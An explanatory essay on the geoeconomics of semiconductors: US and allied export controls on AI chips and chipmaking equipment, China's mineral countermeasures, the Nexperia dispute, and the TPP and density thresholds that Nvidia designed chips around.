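A state concerned with absolute gains asks whether a deal makes it better off, while one concerned with relative gains asks whether it gains more than its rival. The American strategist Edward Luttwak popularised the term "geoeconomics" for the second way of thinking about commerce in his 1990 essay *From Geopolitics to Geo-Economics*. He described it as "the admixture of the logic of conflict with the methods of commerce", with investment capital in place of firepower and market share in place of military bases.

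Luttwak thought he had invented the word "geoeconomics", but Mallin and Sidaway (2023), in *Critical geoeconomics*, found it in German writing of the early twentieth century, including a 1925 book on the subject by Arthur Dix, and later in American military training materials. They also point out that Luttwak's essay, which claimed that commercial methods were displacing military ones, appeared in the same summer that Iraq invaded Kuwait. Luttwak limited the claim to the leading powers, whose elites, he thought, no longer saw any use in fighting one another. Advocates of today's chip controls are gloomier and worry about an actual war between the United States and China.

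Critics of this outlook say that chasing relative gains leaves both sides poorer. Both sides usually gain from a sale, or they wouldn't agree to it. According to *Unclear and Present Danger*, a review in The National Interest of Luttwak's later book on the subject, he accepts that trade is not zero-sum but regards the losing side's gains as largely illusory. That view is hard to defend if only income is at stake, because a country that buys cheap memory chips and builds good computers with them is better off.

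Critics add that both sides may end up less safe. If one state restricts exports to protect itself, the other sees a threat, builds its own industry and restricts something in return, which alarms the first state. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Trade may also discourage war by giving influential people on each side something to lose, and restrictions weaken that restraint.

The best reply comes from Gowa and Mansfield's externality, which turns a relative gain for the rival into an absolute loss for the seller. In another invented example, a chip sale earns the seller's country $10 million and is worth $30 million to its rival. If the rival's military gains force the seller to spend an extra 50 cents on defence for every dollar of that benefit, the seller spends $15 million and ends up $5 million worse off. Refusing the sale would then make sense even for a government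 that didn't care about being ahead. The sale is worth making if the extra defence costs less than about 33 cents per dollar of the rival's benefit.

But this assumes that a refusal achieves its purpose and has no further consequences.

| What the seller's country does | Its net result |
|---|---|
| Sells | –$5 million |
| Refuses, and the rival goes without | $0 |
| Refuses, and the rival retaliates at a cost to it of $8 million | –$8 million |
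| Refuses, and the rival buys an equal chip elsewhere | –$15 million |

The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less when there are many states. A country that gives up $10 million to cost its rival $30 million gains relative to that rival but loses relative to every other country, including whichever one makes the sale instead.

Refusing to sell to a rival therefore makes sense when the product would add a lot to the rival's military strength, the rival has no good substitute, and its retaliation would do little harm. An advanced AI chip is much more likely to meet the first two conditions than a washing-machine chip. A general policy of refusing to sell anything that would benefit a rival would mostly block sales that don't meet all three conditions.

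### How chips came to count as a security issue

Nobody can measure with much precision how likely a blockade is or how much a rival's data centre would harm a country's defence. So governments have to act on someone's judgement, which gives a lot of influence to whoever can persuade them that a threat is serious.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this kind of persuasion securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It begins with a "securitising move", in which someone with authority, often a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and asks for measures beyond normal politics. The issue becomes securitised only if the relevant audience accepts the claim and so tolerates measures it would otherwise have resisted, such as secrecy or limits on ordinary rights. The move is more likely to succeed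 if the speaker has standing and the supposed threat resembles things people already fear.

They thought economic issues were hard to securitise on economic grounds alone. Firms in a market economy are supposed to fail sometimes, so a company's collapse rarely counts as a threat to survival. An economic loss is easier to securitise when it could weaken the military or give a foreign state power over essential supplies, and both concerns apply to chips.

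Donnelly's history of European policy fits this account. In 2009 the EU's own security research institute argued that officials should consider technology transfers to China in terms of power and security. The European Commission's 2015 digital strategy nevertheless did not address where network equipment came from. Priorities began to shift only around 2018 and 2019, amid a trade dispute with the United States and a wave of Chinese investment in European technology companies. Meanwhile, American officials had been warning European governments that Huawei's 5G equipment would expose them to Chinese spying. European governments accepted this only in part, so Washington saw the equipment as a security threat while some European capitals saw it as closer to an ordinary purchase.

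The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, and Buzan and his colleagues deliberately left aside whether the threat is real. A successful securitising move can rest on a sound warning, but it tends to make the warning harder to check. Officials who invoke security can keep their evidence secret, and critics who ask about cost may seem to put money ahead of survival.

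## Chokepoints and how states use them

Officials who have convinced people that chips are a security matter still need a way to stop the trade. The United States now decides which Chinese firms a Taiwanese factory may supply, even though a government's laws normally stop at its borders. It can do this because a few companies handle steps that everyone else depends on, and a state with legal power over those companies can also put pressure on their customers.

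### Hubs in a network

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe the world economy as a set of networks made up of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. A few nodes, called hubs, usually have far more ties than the rest. Hubs form because newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that many others already use, costs fall with scale, and well-connected firms learn faster. Companies build hubs to save money, but governments later find that they can use them for their own purposes.

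Their main example from finance is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative.

A state can use a hub to collect information about everyone who deals with the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. A state can also stop others from using the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

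A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub, along with suitable laws and agencies, to monitor what passes through it or cut others off from it. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies and cables, and the National Security Agency had the legal powers to tap it. But the United States had no law that let it order American internet firms to cut other countries off. With SWIFT, it could both monitor and block, provided the Europeans agreed.

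Hirschman's account dealt with pairs of countries such as Germany and Bulgaria, but a state that controls a hub can hurt a firm that buys nothing from it directly. Farrell and Newman also disagreed with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence to be mostly mutual and to become more equal as more hubs appeared. They accepted that some markets work more like that. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single state can easily cut off a buyer.

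Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips well but not perfectly. Banks use SWIFT largely because other banks do, whereas chipmakers buy from ASML because no other company can make an EUV machine. Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only in passing. Export licensing still produces both of the effects they describe. The licensing agency can block a sale, and because exporters have to name the buyer and the intended use, it learns who is buying what even when it approves the sale.

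### How Washington governs a chip made in Taiwan

The main American tool for reaching foreign factories is the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose Huawei designs a processor in China and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. No American company is a party to the deal. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* nevertheless brings the chip under US law in four steps:

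1. **American content.** US rules already cover foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value, or 10% for destinations such as Iran. A bare chip from TSMC may contain no American parts, so this test would miss it.
2. **American tools.** The chip counts as a "direct product" if it comes directly from certain US technology or software. It also counts if a machine essential to producing it does, wherever that machine was built. TSMC's fabs use American equipment, so the chip qualifies.
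3. **The buyer.** Huawei is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive controlled goods. A footnote to its entry triggers the rule whenever the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that Huawei is a party to the transaction.
4. **The licence.** The chip is now subject to US regulations although it has never been near the United States, and TSMC must ask BIS for permission to deliver it.

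If TSMC ignored US export rules, BIS could fine it and restrict its access to American machines, spare parts and software, which would cost it far more than Huawei's orders were worth. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

BIS has since written several more versions. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes the version for Huawei as a "playbook" that the agency reused in 2022 against other Chinese organisations. It also announced a version for Russia less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. These are the versions that matter most for chips:

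| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Buyers or destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any item made with specified US technology, software or machines | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | Much the same | Listed Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing |
| Advanced computing (2022) | Chips above set performance limits, and computers containing them | China at first, later more countries |
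| Equipment (2024) | The most sensitive chipmaking machines | China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| Footnote 5 (2024) | A wider range of chipmaking machines | Listed firms linked to advanced chip production |

By April 2026 the footnote 5 version also covered equipment going to any plant in China that makes advanced processors or DRAM, whether or not its owner was on the list.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department went further and issued guidance that presumed Huawei's Ascend AI chips had been made in breach of US rules, which put anyone using them in any country at legal risk. According to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*, the Chinese commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could therefore face a penalty from one government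 for obeying the other.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

The United States could not keep chipmaking equipment out of China by itself. American firms are strong in etching, deposition and inspection, but ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon are Japanese. When BIS restricted American equipment in October 2022, foreign competitors were free to take some of the lost orders. In Farrell and Newman's theory, states have to cooperate when a hub is spread over several jurisdictions, and Japan and the Netherlands did cooperate with the United States. Japan's equipment controls took effect in July 2023, and in September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines.

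The allies did not control everything Washington wanted, so BIS pressed them. For certain older immersion machines bound for advanced fabs, it removed the 25% threshold for controlled American content, so that a single controlled American part could bring a Dutch machine under US law. It exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. The Netherlands listed them in September 2024, which moved decisions on exporting those machines from Washington to The Hague.

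BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same approach more broadly, after the agency found that Chinese firms were still buying foreign equipment made with US technology or containing chips that depended on it. BIS reasoned that American tools are so common in chip factories that practically every chip has passed through one. Suppliers should therefore presume that the footnote 5 version of the rule covers any relevant machine containing a chip, which includes nearly all such machines.

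BIS then largely exempted suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and other listed countries, reasoning that their governments could control the equipment themselves. These allies can write their own rules, but they know that Washington could impose its rules instead. A good deal of equipment still reaches China under this arrangement, as ASML's continuing sales there show, while the United States avoids an open dispute with the two governments whose help it most needs.

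### China's minerals and technology

China has its own chokepoints, mostly in materials. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) puts China's share of the world's gallium supply at 99% in 2024. China also mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets that year and produced 91% of the refined output, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gave its commerce ministry the legal powers to restrict these exports.

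In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any destination. In December 2024, a day after BIS's new equipment rule took effect, it banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and "superhard" materials such as synthetic diamond. In April 2025, amid a dispute over President Trump's tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

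On 9 October 2025 China announced a rule that closely resembled the American one. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export goods made outside China if they contained more than 0.1% Chinese material or were made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths. The 0.1% threshold is far stricter than the usual American 25%. The rule also barred licences for military users.

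Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until 27 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals.

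Each side complained that the other was not keeping to the agreement, and American officials said magnets were arriving too slowly. On 5 August 2026 China responded to a series of US restrictions by tightening controls on drone parts sold to the United States, sanctioning several American organisations, and opening a security investigation into office printers and copiers that run foreign software. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) lists these and other steps.

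China's commerce ministry next proposed controls on AI, publishing a draft on 16 October 2026 that covers 23 technologies, some of them for AI models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to letting foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that Chinese developers have already made public would be exempt. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk. China does not dominate AI as it dominates gallium, so these controls are probably meant more to limit the transfer of capabilities than to gain leverage over buyers.

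The truce was due to expire in November, but the two governments extended it by two months. On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rules to 10 January 2027. A week later, the United States announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries would also need a licence. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both threatened a response.

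Beijing could easily have responded to the new American rule by letting the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it also extended that suspension by two months. By early December it had announced no countermeasure aimed at the rule, but that could change when the suspensions run out in January.

| Chinese measure | State in early December 2026 |
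|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users (2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules, including the 0.1% test (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
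| Controls on 23 AI technologies (October 2026) | Draft, with advance registration |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that Beijing had extended a pause on its measures against the United States without giving up its export control system (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Licences still matter while the bans are suspended, because officials can slow a shipment by taking longer over the paperwork.

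### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It mostly makes diodes and transistors, many of which sell for a few cents, and a single car can contain hundreds of them. Nexperia made much of its silicon in Europe and sent it to Dongguan in southern China for cutting and packaging, the same division of labour that Fairchild began in Hong Kong in 1961. The head of Nexperia's Chinese arm told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments came out of the Dongguan plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

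The Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia at the end of September 2025 because it feared that Wingtech would move operations to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. On 4 October Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia chips packaged in China. Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, describes immediate shortages among carmakers. Honda halted a plant in Mexico at the end of October and cut production in the United States and Canada.

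Other companies make similar parts, so Nexperia was not a chokepoint in the way ASML is. But carmakers must test and approve a replacement component, which can take months, and a car cannot leave the factory with a part missing. During those months, carmakers depended on the Dongguan plant almost as if it were a monopoly. As in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the price of a part was a poor guide to the cost of losing it.

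China eased the export ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention later that month. But Nexperia stayed split. The European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese side had not paid for them. The Chinese side looked for other wafers and announced in March 2026 that it was making chips independently. The European managers have been expanding plants elsewhere.

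The two sides are now fighting in court:

- In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles company disputes, ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia's management.
- In May a Chinese court accepted a claim by Wingtech for 8 billion yuan, roughly €1 billion. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) explains that Wingtech relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and treats the Dutch measures as discrimination against a Chinese company.
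- In early November, Nexperia began proceedings in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that Wingtech and others had built a competing supply chain in China. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports Wingtech's denial.
- In mid-November the Enterprise Chamber placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, and Wingtech's shares fell 8.6% in a day, by Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

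The Dutch government had legal power over the company and its European wafers, while the Chinese government had legal power over the packaging. Although each could stop the other, neither could make the business work alone. So far, this has split one complete supply chain into two partial ones.

### Threats, insulation and fragmentation

Economists have studied when this kind of duplication is worth its cost. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, the hegemon, that supplies something other countries want. The other governments move first, by taxing or restricting the hegemon's product or subsidising a home alternative. The hegemon then threatens to cut off foreign firms unless they do something costly, such as pay money or stop trading with a third country.

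A firm gives in to a hegemon's demands if it would lose less by complying than by being cut off. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with access and what it could earn without it. Economies of scale widen this gap, because they make the hegemon's product cheaper and leave every alternative too small to compete.

Governments that expect threats build up alternatives to the systems they share with other countries. Each ignores the harm this does to the others, since a shared system becomes less useful as members leave. In the simplest model, which concerns payment systems like SWIFT, every country cuts itself off completely and relies on its own system. All end up worse off than they would be without threats or defences. The hegemon loses too, so it can gain by credibly promising to limit its threats, for example through an international organisation. A truce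 that lasts two months at a time is a weak promise of this sort.

Clayton and colleagues also find that power depends very unevenly on market share. When the hegemon withholds its supply, the effective price of a country's imports of that input rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where s is the share of those imports that the hegemon controls and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. A higher σ means easier switching. The values of σ here are only illustrations.

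| Share controlled | Price multiplies by (σ = 2, hard to switch) | Price multiplies by (σ = 5, easier to switch) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |

If switching suppliers is hard, a country that cuts its dependence on one supplier from 99% to 90% removes most of the threat from that supplier. Clayton and colleagues conclude that governments could get much of the security they want with little fragmentation if they concentrated on the few inputs that come almost entirely from one supplier.

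That is a useful guide for gallium but much less so for EUV machines, because nobody can buy even a tenth of them from another company. The model also assumes a single hegemon, although the United States and China can both make threats. Its estimates, based on 2019 data for broad sectors, attribute much of American power to finance and nearly all of China's to manufacturing. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that such broad sectors can hide a narrow input like rare earths.

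A related paper of June 2026 helps to explain why Washington works through both companies and governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a hegemon does well to threaten firms when a demand costs the firm little but is worth a lot to the hegemon. Dropping Huawei cost TSMC some revenue, but the United States thought it important to national security. Governments are harder to pressure, but they can influence firms that the hegemon cannot easily reach. This may partly explain why BIS left ASML mostly to the Dutch.

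### How long a chokepoint lasts

Many critics of export controls argue that a chokepoint loses its force once a state uses it, because the targets then have a reason to find alternatives. Farrell and Newman gave this warning themselves. In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American suppliers, which seems to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Investors expected a similar response to the November 2026 rule, and SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9% in a day. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had more to fear from its allies than from its rivals, since European countries already control some hubs and could build others.

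Defenders of the controls reply that working around them can take many years. The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, and China still has only prototypes. More than three years after China introduced its gallium licences, American buyers still benefit from Beijing's suspension of its ban. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. A year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, Western efforts to diversify were years away from producing much.

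Chokepoints are hard to replace for different reasons. China lacks the knowledge to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and acquiring it takes a long time even with plenty of money. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and other countries know how to extract it, but Chinese producers do so more cheaply. A new gallium plant in Europe or America could go bankrupt if China lifted its restrictions and the price fell. China may therefore protect its position better by suspending a ban than by enforcing it.

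How much a state gives up by using a chokepoint also depends on what the target would have done otherwise. BIS itself says that China's leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so American controls probably sped up an existing effort more than they started one. If China was going to replace its foreign suppliers anyway, the United States gave up less by using its position early.

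A threat also stays effective longer than a cut-off, because a firm that can keep its supplier by complying has less need to look for another. American controls on the most advanced chips mostly deny access, and Chinese buyers can do little to regain it, which leaves them to smuggle chips, rent them or build their own. China's mineral controls are closer to threats, since Beijing has suspended the harshest of them in return for American restraint and can bring them back in January.

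## Dual-use chips and the thresholds that define them

The United States denies Chinese buyers its most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters exactly which chips are covered by setting numerical thresholds, chiefly a limit on how fast a chip can calculate. It has changed the thresholds several times since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below them.

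### One chip with many uses

A dual-use product has both civilian and military uses. Governments can sometimes restrict only the version an army would want. For example, they can restrict only the most precise machine tools, which few ordinary workshops need. This works badly for AI chips because civilian customers also want the fastest ones.

Most of an AI chip's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An online shop can use an H100 to decide which shoes to recommend, and a weapons laboratory can use the same H100 to simulate a missile in flight. Only the software changes, so an inspector learns little about the chip's use by looking at it. Training a general model is even harder to classify, because it happens before anyone has settled what the model is for. The finished model might draft advertisements and also help someone break into a power company's network.

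The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad American rule in 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* lists the uses that worried officials, including military planning and logistics, radar and jamming, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, makes it harder to tell what an item is for. It therefore required licences for chips going to any buyer in China, not just military ones.

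Simulation and AI need slightly different chips. Physics simulations usually store each number with 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over many steps, while AI models work well with 16, 8 or even 4. American controls on computers used to focus on simulation. In 2006, BIS replaced its measure of computer speed with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts 64-bit operations (Federal Register, 2006).

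Nvidia has since put most of its effort into lower precision. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between two and four years to double. In 2025 AMD's best data-centre chip was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work. The case for restricting the newest Nvidia chips therefore rests much more on AI than on traditional weapons simulation.

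### How the rules measure a chip

The current measure, total processing performance (TPP), suits AI better. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations, so a chip doesn't score higher merely because it uses shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second can often perform 600 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 4,800 either way. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

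Exporters must use the chip's theoretical peak speed, taking the highest the manufacturer claims. They leave out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros, which can double the advertised figure. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as on most data sheets.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Four chips that each had a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres would slightly outperform an H100, yet each would pass under a TPP limit of 4,800. Each has a density of 13.3, high enough to restrict it. A designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors, because only circuits with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.

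The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets two bands of limits for data-centre chips, and a chip falls into a band if it meets either of that band's two tests.

| Band | First test | Second test | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
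| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the upper limit. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4, so it also meets the second test in the upper band.

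Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. This is usually rounded to 2,400, but Nvidia designed the chip to stay below that number, where the lower band begins. The H20's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just below the 3.2 in the other test. The 2023 limits therefore required neither a licence nor a notification to export it.

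Nvidia could hardly have made the H20 any faster without crossing the thresholds. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs an area of more than 750 square millimetres to keep its performance density under 3.2, and the H20 is slightly larger than that. At a TPP of 2,400 or above, the density would have to stay under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres. Lithography machines can't print a single chip much larger than about 860 square millimetres, so Nvidia would have had to join several pieces of silicon.

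BIS applies looser rules to chips for gaming and other consumer uses. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is controlled only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and even then the exporter could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. The company soon offered China a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

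### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections can leave fast processors idle. BIS seems to have based both limits on Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100.

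The A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China, were essentially the A100 and H100 with the links between chips cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic. These changes were legal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that BIS later dropped the link-speed measure around which Nvidia had designed the chips.

BIS dropped its interconnect limit in October 2023, after concluding that chips under the old limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Processing performance alone was now enough to restrict a chip, so the new rule covered the A800 and H800. With the interconnect limit gone, Nvidia gave the H20 a fast interconnect again and cut its computing speed instead.

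| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The second round of limits worked better than the first. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, while the H20 has about 15% as much. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, the fastest of its chips they studied, had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best allowed under the stricter limits. They attribute the stricter limits to a January 2025 rule, but BIS had already set them in October 2023.

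TPP does not account for memory, and the H20 had more and faster memory than the original H100. Running a trained model for users often depends more on memory than on calculation, so the H20 was much closer to the H100 at that job than its TPP, 15% of the H100's, would suggest. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, citing the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. Officials have since changed course on sales to China, and in January 2026 they opened the way to licences for the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory.

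Mondaq describes a "gray zone" in the 2023 rule, where a chip that stays under the limits but goes against their purpose can later become subject to licensing. A firm that designs a chip to fit the rules therefore can't be sure how long it can sell it.

### Controlling memory separately

A limit on finished chips does not cover the parts a Chinese company needs to build its own. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not joined to the processor until packaging, so a government can restrict it separately. HBM now accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary that argues for tighter controls.

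In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. This density is the speed at which a memory stack delivers data divided by its area. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* describes an exception for memory with a density below 3.3, but only exporters headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries can use it.

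The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates how actual products compare with these limits. A stack of HBM2E delivers up to 461 gigabytes a second, so if its area is between 100 and 125 square millimetres, its density is between 3.7 and 4.6, too high for the exception. The older HBM2, at about 3.1, needs a licence under the main limit but can qualify for the exception. China's CXMT was already making HBM2 by early 2026, so the exception gave the country little it could not make itself.

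BIS had hinted at the controls for about nine months, and exporters did not have to comply until 31 December. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies bought about 7 million high-bandwidth memory stacks from Samsung in the final month, on top of 6 million earlier. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so the combined 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million processors.

The memory limit didn't apply to HBM that was already packaged with a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly took advantage of this by attaching Samsung memory loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove and reuse it. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes the practice has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal.

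### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan described the Biden administration's approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The yard is the set of technologies a government controls, and the height of the fence is how strictly it controls them. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) links the October 2022 rules to remarks Sullivan had made three weeks earlier and calls them "a sweeping change". The argument for the approach has four premises:

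1. Officials can identify the technologies that would add most to a rival's military strength.
2. There are few of them, so most trade can carry on as before.
3. Allies that make the same things will restrict them too.
4. The lead this protects is worth the lost sales, the retaliation and the rival's efforts to find substitutes.

If all four premises hold, a country can prioritize security inside the yard and efficiency everywhere else. This made the idea attractive to people who wanted to restrict China's military without giving up trade. AI chips have posed problems for each premise, though not equally.

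### Whether the yard has an edge

Critics of the first premise argue that a general-purpose technology has no natural threshold. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 is not importantly different from one with a TPP of 2,368, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, at extra cost. BIS partly conceded this when it described chips in the lower band as ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems.

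Defenders can reply that many useful laws set arbitrary limits. Driving at 71 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 69, but a speed limit of 70 still makes roads safer. An export limit can likewise make a large AI system more expensive without making it impossible to build. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, along with the extra electricity, space and cables.

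The comparison with speed limits has a weakness, because Nvidia can redesign its chips around the measure. In the A800 it reduced only the feature that BIS measured, and in the H20 it kept features that BIS did not measure. Limiting several features leaves less room for such redesigns but makes the rules harder to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. It had designed its rules to spare ordinary commercial supply chains, and in December 2024 it acknowledged that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

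### Why the yard keeps growing

The first rule covered chips going to China that exceeded both limits. A year later BIS restricted chips over either of two limits and extended the licence requirement to some 40 other countries, though it presumed approval for most buyers there. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists eight major actions in the December 2024 package, beginning with memory. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List. The November 2026 rule on data centres extended the controls beyond hardware to computing power that Chinese companies rent.

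Some of this growth comes from closing gaps in the controls rather than widening their aim. Adding the A800 and H800 in 2023 brought the rule closer to what BIS had originally wanted. BIS extended the controls to other countries for a similar reason, because it believed that Chinese companies were buying chips through them.

A fixed limit also covers more products over time as chips get faster. If a chip has a quarter of the permitted TPP today and its successors double in speed every 1.43 years, they will reach the limit in less than three years. BIS exempted most consumer chips partly for this reason. AI Frontiers proposes tying the limits to what China can make for itself in large quantities, so that they rise as Chinese industry improves. This would keep American firms from losing sales to equally good Chinese products. But BIS would need to know how many working chips Chinese factories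 produce, and those factories have good reason to hide this.

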